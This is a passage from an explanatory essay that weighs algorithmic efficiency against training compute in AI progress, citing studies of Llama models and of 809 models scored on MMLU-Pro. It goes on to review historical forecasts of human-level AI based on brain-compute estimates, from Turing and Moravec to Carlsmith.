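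With k known, they could calculate b for every model. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same increase from computation alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much computation (e^(0.297/0.168)). So by this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given ability at the frontier falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

The best models' total ability rose by about 0.55 a year. If methods supplied 0.30 of that, computation supplied 0.25, which corresponds to growth of about 4.5-fold a year. That is close to the 4.1-fold growth in training compute that other researchers have measured, so the figures fit together. They give methods slightly more than half of the credit. But the three Llama families disagree about the value of computation:

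| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain a year | Methods' share of the yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 47% |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 73% |

Ho and colleagues distrust the result for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to drop it. Allowing for this disagreement and for statistical error, the yearly gain could be from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Companies may have better figures for their own methods, and Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year.

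### The falling cost of old results

The 6-fold figure describes the most capable models of their time. These models are not always the most efficient, because a developer who wants the best result may use a lot of computation inefficiently. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the best methods at each date, they found a gain of about 9-fold a year, with a range from 3 to 40.

The computation needed to match an old result falls even faster. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates that it falls about 60-fold a year. A commenter objects that this figure depends on models such as Llama and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Inefficient models are easy to catch up with, so the commenter would report separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama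 and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give another example. At the start of 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. By early 2025, Nvidia's Minitron 4B had reached the same score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. When they included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

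Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger trained model and retraining what was left. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP is roughly the compute used for the retraining, and it excludes the larger model's training. A low figure like this is correct for a developer who already has a strong model, but not for one starting from nothing.

### Gains that grow with computation

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. In experiments called ablations, they took a small modern Transformer and undid improvements one at a time, such as those to the rule for adjusting the parameters or to the way the network keeps track of word order. After each change, they measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss.

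Most of the improvements yielded less than a twofold gain, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTM networks with Transformers, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain. But when Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes, they measured a gain of only 7.9-fold, because the improvements' effects partly overlap.

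They then included estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. The figure for data may be too low, since Patel and Han (2026) measured a 12-fold gain in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, but using 12-fold would raise the total only to about 300-fold.

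Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. As training compute increased, the part of the loss that training can remove fell faster for Transformers (with an exponent of 0.093) than for LSTMs (0.067), so the Transformer's advantage grew as the loss target got harder. If both curves continue, each tenfold increase in a Transformer's training compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

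| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Dividing computation by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| All other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, so that the parts add up. Both have a larger effect at larger scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Data, tokenization or many small inventions could explain the difference, as could an error in either figure.

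The 3,360-fold estimate is very uncertain. The largest runs in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the estimate extrapolates from them to runs about 65,000 times as large. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. The experiment is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage has become.

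If they are right, large developers have gained far more from new methods than small ones have. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 may have been only about 20-fold. Faster chips alone would have given a small developer about 32 times as much computation over ten years.

### Why the rate depends on the baseline

When efficiency gains grow with scale, even the annual rate of algorithmic progress has no single value. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same methods but 4.1 times as much computation as the year before. A researcher who compares these models with LSTMs will find that efficiency improves by 63% a year, because LSTMs fall further behind at each larger scale. After five years, the measured gain will have grown 11.5-fold without any change in the developer's methods.

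A second researcher compares the same models with ordinary Transformers. The mixture of experts gives a 2-fold gain in the first year and, by the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues use, still gives a 2-fold gain in the fifth, so this researcher finds no progress. Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows whether methods have improved since the first year.

The 22,000-fold figure starts from the methods of 2012, so some of it probably reflects growth in computation, which made one old invention, the Transformer, more valuable each year. Ho and colleagues' later estimate has the same problem. They assume that k is the same for all methods because they had too little data to test whether better methods also make extra computation more valuable.

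### What 809 models suggest

Mertens and colleagues give computation much more of the credit than Ho and colleagues do. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this formula:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term measures methods that improved across the whole field, and the developer term measures a company's own methods. The remainder is what is specific to one model.

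The slope of 0.789 means that ten times the computation multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1. With ten times the computation, its odds are 2.2 to 1, so it scores 2.2/3.2, or about 69%. The same increase raises a 10% score to 20% and a 90% score to 95%.

Dividing the other terms by the slope converts them into computation. Between the first and last of three periods, scores at a given level of computation rose by 0.692 on the log-odds scale, which is equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much computation. The differences between developers' own methods were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from each operation, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much.

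Differences between models from the same company were also large. After allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this gap may reflect adaptation after pretraining, since 770 of the models on the main leaderboard came from only 211 base models. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to a single model's score. Across all 809 models, it accounted for 32% of the variation, and 47% remained unexplained after Mertens and colleagues took compute, period and developer into account.

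For the best models, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to computation. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. A logarithm has no natural zero, so shares like these depend on the amount of computation chosen as the starting point. The change between the two models does not have this problem:

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
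|---|---|
| More computation | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The company's own methods | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

Computation alone would have raised the score more than it actually rose. GPT-4.5 did worse than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model of its size and date.

### How firm the result for the best models is

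Two of the numbers behind this table are uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. If the true figure is a tenth of that estimate, computation's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1. The other uncertain number is the slope, which was only 0.467 among the larger models of major developers. At that slope, a tenfold increase in computation would raise a score of 50% to 61% instead of 69%. Computation would then contribute 1.7 of the 2.5, and the gain from shared methods would be about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

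Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and computation again came out as the main cause. But they list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which can't be right. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Even at their peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, the chips could have done only 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, less than a third of the listed figure.

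The likely cause is that the calculation included all 671 billion of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses about 37 billion of them on each token, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times Llama 2 70B's. By the formula, that increase should add about 0.47 to the log-odds. The actual increase in log-odds, as the score rose from 30.2% to 73.2%, was 1.84. Computation then explains only about a quarter of the improvement, and methods the rest.

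The regression is therefore good evidence that more computation raises scores and that models with equal computation differ widely. The claim that computation supplies 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier depends heavily on an unconfirmed figure for one model.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Kaplan gave the opposite account of progress at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he wrote that algorithms had improved so fast in recent years that they accounted for most of the growth in ability, and that a model's loss had become a much better guide to its ability than its training compute. His evidence was that most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's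 chief architect, added that many of them used far less and that outsiders often overestimate the figures.

Kaplan thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, as AI makes research more productive. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. He claims only that the size of the final run is no longer a good guide to the result, not that a company with little hardware could have done the same.

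Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread that backslashN started, points out that the word "most" in the disclosure allows the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper limit also does not show how much Anthropic's training compute grew. If its runs went from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 to just under 10²⁶ in 2026, compute rose almost a hundredfold.

Ho and colleagues' slope, by which ten times the computation adds about 9 points on Epoch AI's index, allows a rough check of whether computation alone could explain a developer's progress. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 140.5, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 169.9. To gain those 29 points from computation alone, Anthropic would have had to increase it about 1,500-fold. If Fable 5 used 10²⁶ FLOP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have used about 7 × 10²², a tenth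 of what Meta used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. That is hard to believe of a leading model, even if Fable 5 used several times more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The check is crude because it applies a slope from Llama models to much stronger models, and because reinforcement learning and long answers contribute to the Claude scores. But the gap is so large that better methods, in this broad sense, must account for much of Anthropic's progress over those sixteen months.

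### Why the two accounts disagree

The studies disagree partly because their data cover different periods. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because the amount of computation those models use to answer was unknown. When they added ten reasoning models, computation's share of frontier progress fell but was still the largest. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, at a higher cost per answer, so a study that leaves these models out misses one of the largest improvements in methods.

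The choice of test seems to matter less. Kaplan's argument is based on an index of many benchmarks, while Mertens and colleagues based their main result on one exam. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of difficult mathematics problems, computation's share for the best models was still 73 to 75%.

The division of credit depends more on what researchers count as computation. Both accounts count only the operations used to train the model. If a company runs a thousand small experiments to find a better training method, the improvement counts as a gain from methods, even though finding it required a lot of hardware. Counting all of Anthropic's computation would probably give computation more credit than Kaplan does.

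Secret data may be the most serious problem. McCandlish's remark suggests that outside estimates for closed models are often too high, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 is 40 times the limit that Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models. Mertens and colleagues used such estimates for only 16 models, too few to change the overall slope much. But those 16 include the best models, and overestimating the best model's computation exaggerates computation's share of progress at the frontier.

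Finally, when the gains from a new method depend on scale, there is no unique way to divide the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computation grows 1,000-fold, and that a new method multiplies effective compute by 2 at the old scale and by 20 at the new one. Effective compute then grows 20,000-fold.

| Order in which one counts the changes | Credit to computation | Credit to the method |
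|---|---|---|
| More computation first, then the new method | 1,000-fold (70%) | 20-fold (30%) |
| New method first, then more computation | 10,000-fold (93%) | 2-fold (7%) |

The percentages are shares of the logarithm, so two researchers could agree on every fact and yet one could report 70% and the other 93%. Mertens and colleagues looked for scale-dependence by letting the slope differ between periods. The slope was about a quarter steeper in the last period than in the first, as one would expect if newer methods made better use of computation, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding.

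But scale-dependence can't explain the whole disagreement. In the invented example, computation gets most of the credit whichever change comes first, because it grew much more than efficiency. For Kaplan's claim to be true, Anthropic's training compute must have grown much less than the growth assumed in the regression for the best models. The difference in dates and the doubtful compute figures are therefore better explanations. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing each model's training compute instead of only a limit for most of them.

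### Progress without more hardware

Scale-dependence also affects predictions about what would happen if hardware stopped growing. Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, the better systems improve them further, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a number called r:

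r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, each round of improvement increases research ability enough to make the next round faster. If r is below 1, progress slows because new ideas become harder to find.

Davidson explains why scale-dependence could make r look too high. In recent years, developers have discovered methods and then used them in ever larger runs, where the methods are worth more. With a fixed stock of chips, a method's value would not grow after its discovery. The size of the error depends on how long computation has been growing since the discovery.

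He illustrates a typical calculation with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Based on its older scaling curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or 3.3-fold. To estimate the gain in a world without new hardware, it should instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the relevant gain is 2.5-fold.

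Davidson concludes that the error is small if companies compare each new model with a recent one, as he guesses they do. This is a good reason not to apply Gundlach and colleagues' results directly, because most of their 3,360-fold gain comes from comparing today's Transformers with LSTMs, and no company would measure a year's progress that way.

However, if r is close to 1, even a small correction could change the prediction. Suppose research effort grew 2.8-fold over the same year. Dividing the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of that growth gives an r of 1.17 with the reported gain and 0.89 with the corrected one, so only the reported gain implies an explosion. Davidson's numbers are made up, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

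His correction also assumes that researchers would keep finding good methods at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues doubt this, because a method that helps only in large runs may look useless in small ones. A laboratory that can't do large runs may therefore never discover its value. DeepSeek-V3 fits both views. DeepSeek trained it with limited access to the best chips, in about an eleventh of the chip-hours Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so better methods can make up for a lot of missing hardware. But as Epoch AI points out, the innovations that helped DeepSeek most were ones that work best at large scale.

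## Predictions from the computing power of the brain, 1950 to 2016

Before any machine came close to human ability, many forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take. They estimated the brain's storage or speed, then extended the trend in computer prices to predict when a machine would match it. This method doesn't predict when the necessary software will exist.

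### Turing's estimate of storage

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, based his forecast on computer memory. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game", now called the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play it well enough that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes.

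The Manchester computer of 1950 stored about 165,000 bits. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and Turing favoured the low end. He thought most of it held visual memories, which a machine answering written questions would not need. More speed was probably unnecessary, since parts of existing computers already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

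That left programming as the main problem. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job. They would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, close to the storage he had specified. He wanted a quicker method and suggested writing a simple program that could learn like a child and then teaching it.

Turing's hardware forecast was correct. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) reports that larger computers had several billion bits of memory by 1995. But no program in 2000 played the imitation game as well as he had predicted. Fluent conversation came more than twenty years later, from language models that need far more storage than he expected. At 16 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 × 10¹² bits, or 2,800 times his figure of 10⁹. Even a model with 600 million parameters, tiny by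 current standards, takes up about ten times his figure.

### The eye and the PDP-10

Hans Moravec was working on computer vision when he wrote his 1976 essay. He compared human sight with the PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, in four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye, so he treated each image as a million points.
2. The part of the brain that handles vision is about 1,000 times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as finding edges. He therefore assumed 1,000 operations per image.
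3. The eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 operations a second on million-point images.
4. The PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on an image a sixteenth of that size, so a full image would take 160 seconds.

The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec then cut the factor to 100,000 because a program can skip some operations on some parts of the image. He also thought the same work would take 10 to 100 times as many machines if it were programmed in interpreted Lisp, a language that AI researchers found easier to use.

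Moravec made a second estimate for the whole brain by counting how many states a system can reach. A system that can move to any of N equally likely states in *t* seconds has a power of log₂(N)/t bits per second. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off every thousandth of a second, the brain's power is 40 × 10¹² bits per second. He calculated an upper limit of 27 million bits per second for the PDP-10, which he cut to 8.5 million because the order of instructions often makes no difference. The brain is therefore between 1.5 and 4.7 million times as powerful as the PDP-10 by this measure, and Moravec called the ratio about a million.

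This measure gives random switching as much weight as useful work. In 1998 Moravec himself rejected counts of switching events, arguing that only the final result of a computation matters.

He expected falling prices to close the gap. He thought $1,000 would already buy a computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, as manufacturers put processors into cars and household appliances, and tenfold in the next five. By 1986, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such computers, enough to match a human.

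### McCarthy's test

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. Besides doubting that more power was either sufficient or necessary, he proposed a test: if speed were all that was missing, somebody should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision in slow motion. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could carry out all 1,000 operations on a million-point image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need only about nine hours.

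The test is good because a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can. It casts doubt on Moravec's statement that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false". But memory was an obstacle. The PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, and a million-point image with eight bits per point would fill most of it.

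Moravec's best answer, already in his essay, was that researchers find the right program by trying many, and a faster machine lets them try more. He compared this with aviation, where a powerful engine gets a crude aircraft off the ground and its builders learn from flying it. McCarthy's slow demonstration could prove that a finished program worked, but it would be little help in finding one, because at 44 hours per image a researcher could process only about 200 images a year. A machine 100,000 times as fast would process that many in about five minutes.

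Researchers later gave demonstrations of this kind. By 1980 a cart at Stanford could steer itself around obstacles, although it took five hours to travel 30 metres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reports vision programs that took about an hour to find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS (ten million instructions per second) and would take about four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. In both cases a slow computer could do the task once people had written the program.

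A computer that does a million operations a second, roughly the PDP-10's speed, would be too slow for today's methods. It would take about four and a half years to produce a thousand-token answer from Chinchilla, and 19 billion years to train the model, longer than the universe has existed. McCarthy's test works for programs that people write by hand, but when a program has to learn from a huge body of data, a slow computer can make any demonstration impossible.

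Some researchers now regard Moravec's 1976 essay as vindicated. A blog post, *The compute theory of everything* (2026), quotes Samuel Albanie, who had spent months designing specialised vision networks before a simple system with far more pretraining compute outperformed them in 2021. The blogger replies that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. Albanie is right that Moravec identified a shortage that most of his colleagues ignored, but Moravec also predicted human-level AI around 1986, and it did not arrive anywhere near then.

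### How Moravec's date moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains how his forecasts changed. In the mid-1970s he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the hardware in ten years. By the end of the decade he expected it to take twenty years, with an effort like that put into weapons laboratories. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10,000 computer would do 10¹³ operations a second, enough for a human brain, by about 2020 or 2030.

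His 1998 estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He predicted that home computers would reach this speed before 2030, and in later accounts he put the price of such a computer at about $1,000.

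The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate. In a published discussion of the paper, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume would lower the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100. Sandberg's own calculation, based on the connections between groups of neurons, gave 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

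Moravec thought chess supported his figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position. An ordinary computer would therefore need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, or one thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that share, so almost any estimate of the brain's power could have passed this check.

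Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold and cut the price he assumed for the computer tenfold. His forecast now required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, yet his date stayed at about 2030. Computer prices had begun to fall faster, and when computing per dollar doubles every year, it grows a hundredfold in less than seven years. This is why forecasters who disagreed widely about the brain could still predict similar dates.

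### Why software was supposed to keep up

Moravec based his belief that software would follow hardware on a long stall in AI research. From 1960 to 1990, the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, even though computing became vastly cheaper, because funding fell as fast as prices. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes laboratories going from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to each program grew, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

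Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec had chosen his examples from fields that needed fast computers, such as speech and image recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason. They worked on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge a program contained, where faster chips might not help. Moravec answered that human intuition needs terabytes of knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. This largely concedes the point, because a faster processor does not come with the knowledge. Developers later supplied this knowledge by training networks on large collections of text, which uses computation to extract it instead of requiring people to enter it by hand.

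Hanson also asked whether the field should dismiss most of its researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer and the cost of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs a million times that speed, or about twenty doublings. Dismissing researchers frees salary money to buy faster machines for those who remain.

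| Researchers | Speed of each computer in year 1 | Year in which the hardware is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | 20 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | 19 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | 17 |
| 10 | about 10,000 MIPS | 14 |

Moravec did not think that ten people could succeed in fourteen years. Discoveries depend partly on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so the number of attempts matters as well as the speed of the machines. Hanson pointed out that the model lacked a formula for how success depends on both. Without one, the model does not support the assumption that 1,000 researchers will finish in the year the hardware is ready.

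Moravec argued that trial and error would be enough. He estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. Engineers had already repeated much of that work, and they could also look at the brain for hints. This argument makes success plausible in the long run, but it can't be used to predict when it will happen.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Other writers drew similar conclusions from the same trend. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected better hardware to lead to greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results in thirty years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *How Long Before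 Superintelligence?* (1998), from estimates of the brain's processing power, that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has consistently predicted human-level machines for 2029, according to *HEPP*, a 2009 Foresight Institute post. He assumed that engineers would have to copy the brain's circuits at the level of single neurons. The post estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying up to 10¹¹ neurons by up to 10⁴ connections each and up to 100 firings a second. This gives 10¹⁷ operations a second, which it lowers to 10¹⁶ because the brain rarely runs at full capacity. Kurzweil's better-known date of 2045 is for the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence would transform civilisation. That date comes from his 2005 book, according to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*.

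The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, by contrast, held that existing computers were powerful enough, which in 2007 meant about 10¹¹ operations a second for a good PC. Kurzweil's figure is 100,000 times higher, a gap that would take computers twenty years to close at the growth rate the post assumes.

### Hardware and ability scored separately

The table compares these forecasts with what happened up to late 2026.

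| Forecast | Predicted hardware | Actual hardware | Predicted ability | Actual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits of storage by about 2000 | Right: larger machines had more by 1995 | Plays the imitation game well by about 2000 | Wrong: more than 20 years late |
| Moravec, 1976 | A million PDP-10s' worth for $1 million by 1986 | Wrong: about 2004 | Human equivalence within reach by 1986 | Wrong |
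| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second for $10,000 by 2020–2030 | Right: reached by about 2009 | Human-level robots by 2020–2030 | Not yet |
| Vinge, 1993 | Continued growth | Right | Greater-than-human intelligence by 2023, or by 2030 at the latest | Not by 2023; later date still open |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 before 2030 | Close: about $10,000 in 2020 | AI "around 2020" | Wrong |
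| Moravec, 2000 | 5,000 MIPS for robots by 2010 | Right: PCs had about 100,000 MIPS by 2007 | Robots that can do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ operations a second, cheaply, in the late 2020s | Still open | Human-level machines by 2029 | Still open |

The hardware forecasts did well except the one for 1986, which started from a wrong estimate. Moravec thought in 1976 that $1,000 would buy nearly a PDP-10's worth of computing. By his later figures, that much computing still cost $1,000 in 1990. The 2004 date comes from a cluster at Virginia Tech that did more than 10¹³ operations a second and cost about $6 million, so a tenth of its power cost about $600,000.

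The comparisons are rough because the later machines work differently. In 2009 a $500 graphics card did about two trillion operations a second, so five of them matched the power Moravec called for in 1988. But a graphics card reaches that speed only on large batches of identical arithmetic, whereas Moravec counted general instructions.

All five predicted dates for AI abilities that have passed were too early. The forecast for 2010 is the clearest test because the hardware arrived early. Moravec expected robots with 5,000 MIPS to have lizard-level minds and to handle almost any simple chore. Good PCs had twenty times that much power in 2007, but the robots still did not exist in 2010. The graphics cards of 2009 provided computing power at a price that the Foresight Institute's post had not expected until about 2020. The post said its writer would be happy to try to build an AI on such cheap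 hardware, but human-level AI did not follow.

The later forecasts were still better than the main alternative. Moravec wrote in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers expected human-level machines to take a few centuries. AI systems have since proved long-standing mathematical conjectures, so his guess of a few decades now looks much closer. However, he expected robots to move and see like simple animals first and machines to reason like humans last, whereas language models learned to write and reason while robots still struggled with housework.

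### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for a much more careful estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, sets out four methods:

1. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.
2. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up to the whole, as Moravec did with the retina.
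3. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, so a brain with a known power supply can erase only so many bits a second.
4. The communication method works from how much information the brain can move between its parts.

He relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, imitating them takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The calculation behind Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ assumed that neurons fire up to 100 times a second, so the firing rate alone can change the answer by a factor of a hundred or more.

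Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), shows that estimates of the brain's computing power based on the retina differ by a factor of up to a hundred million. Moravec's estimate for the retina counted only the detection of edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to different light. The brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or some other quantity. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, while scaling up from recent neural networks that imitate the retina's output more closely gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

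In 1976, Moravec made a rough calculation similar to the limit method. By his figures, a 40-watt brain could generate at most about 10²² bits per second. One FLOP involves many bit changes, so the limit in FLOP per second should be lower.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing one. The existing bridge may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. An estimate of the brain's computing power therefore can't establish the minimum that AI needs, and it shows that an amount is enough only for someone who already has suitable software.

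His figures also leave out other hardware needs, such as memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections in a brain simulation, so he had to regenerate them at every step.

### Running a mind and training one

In 2020 ten V100 chips, together costing about $100,000, could do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 400 times as many. So by Carlsmith's best guess, the hardware to run a human-level mind probably existed. He warned that this did not mean such a mind was near, since training a system takes far more computation than using it. An image-recognition network called ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself during training.

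Moravec had partly foreseen this. In 1998 he suggested that factories would train robot software on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers and then copy it into every robot. At full speed, his $1,000 computer of the 2020s could generate a thousand-token answer from Chinchilla in 1.4 seconds, but training the model on it would take 187 years. The factory's supercomputer could train it in 68 days, a realistic length for a training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit for most 2026 Claude models, would take that supercomputer about 32 years.

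One can also use the brain to estimate how much computation training requires. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in thirty years, less than twice what Chinchilla's training took. Chinchilla did not have the abilities of a thirty-year-old, so either its training used computation much less efficiently than a brain does, or the estimate leaves out something important, such as what evolution had built into the brain before birth. Carlsmith left training requirements to his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Eliezer Yudkowsky later criticized her forecasts, which were based on brain estimates.

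### One premise, early and late dates

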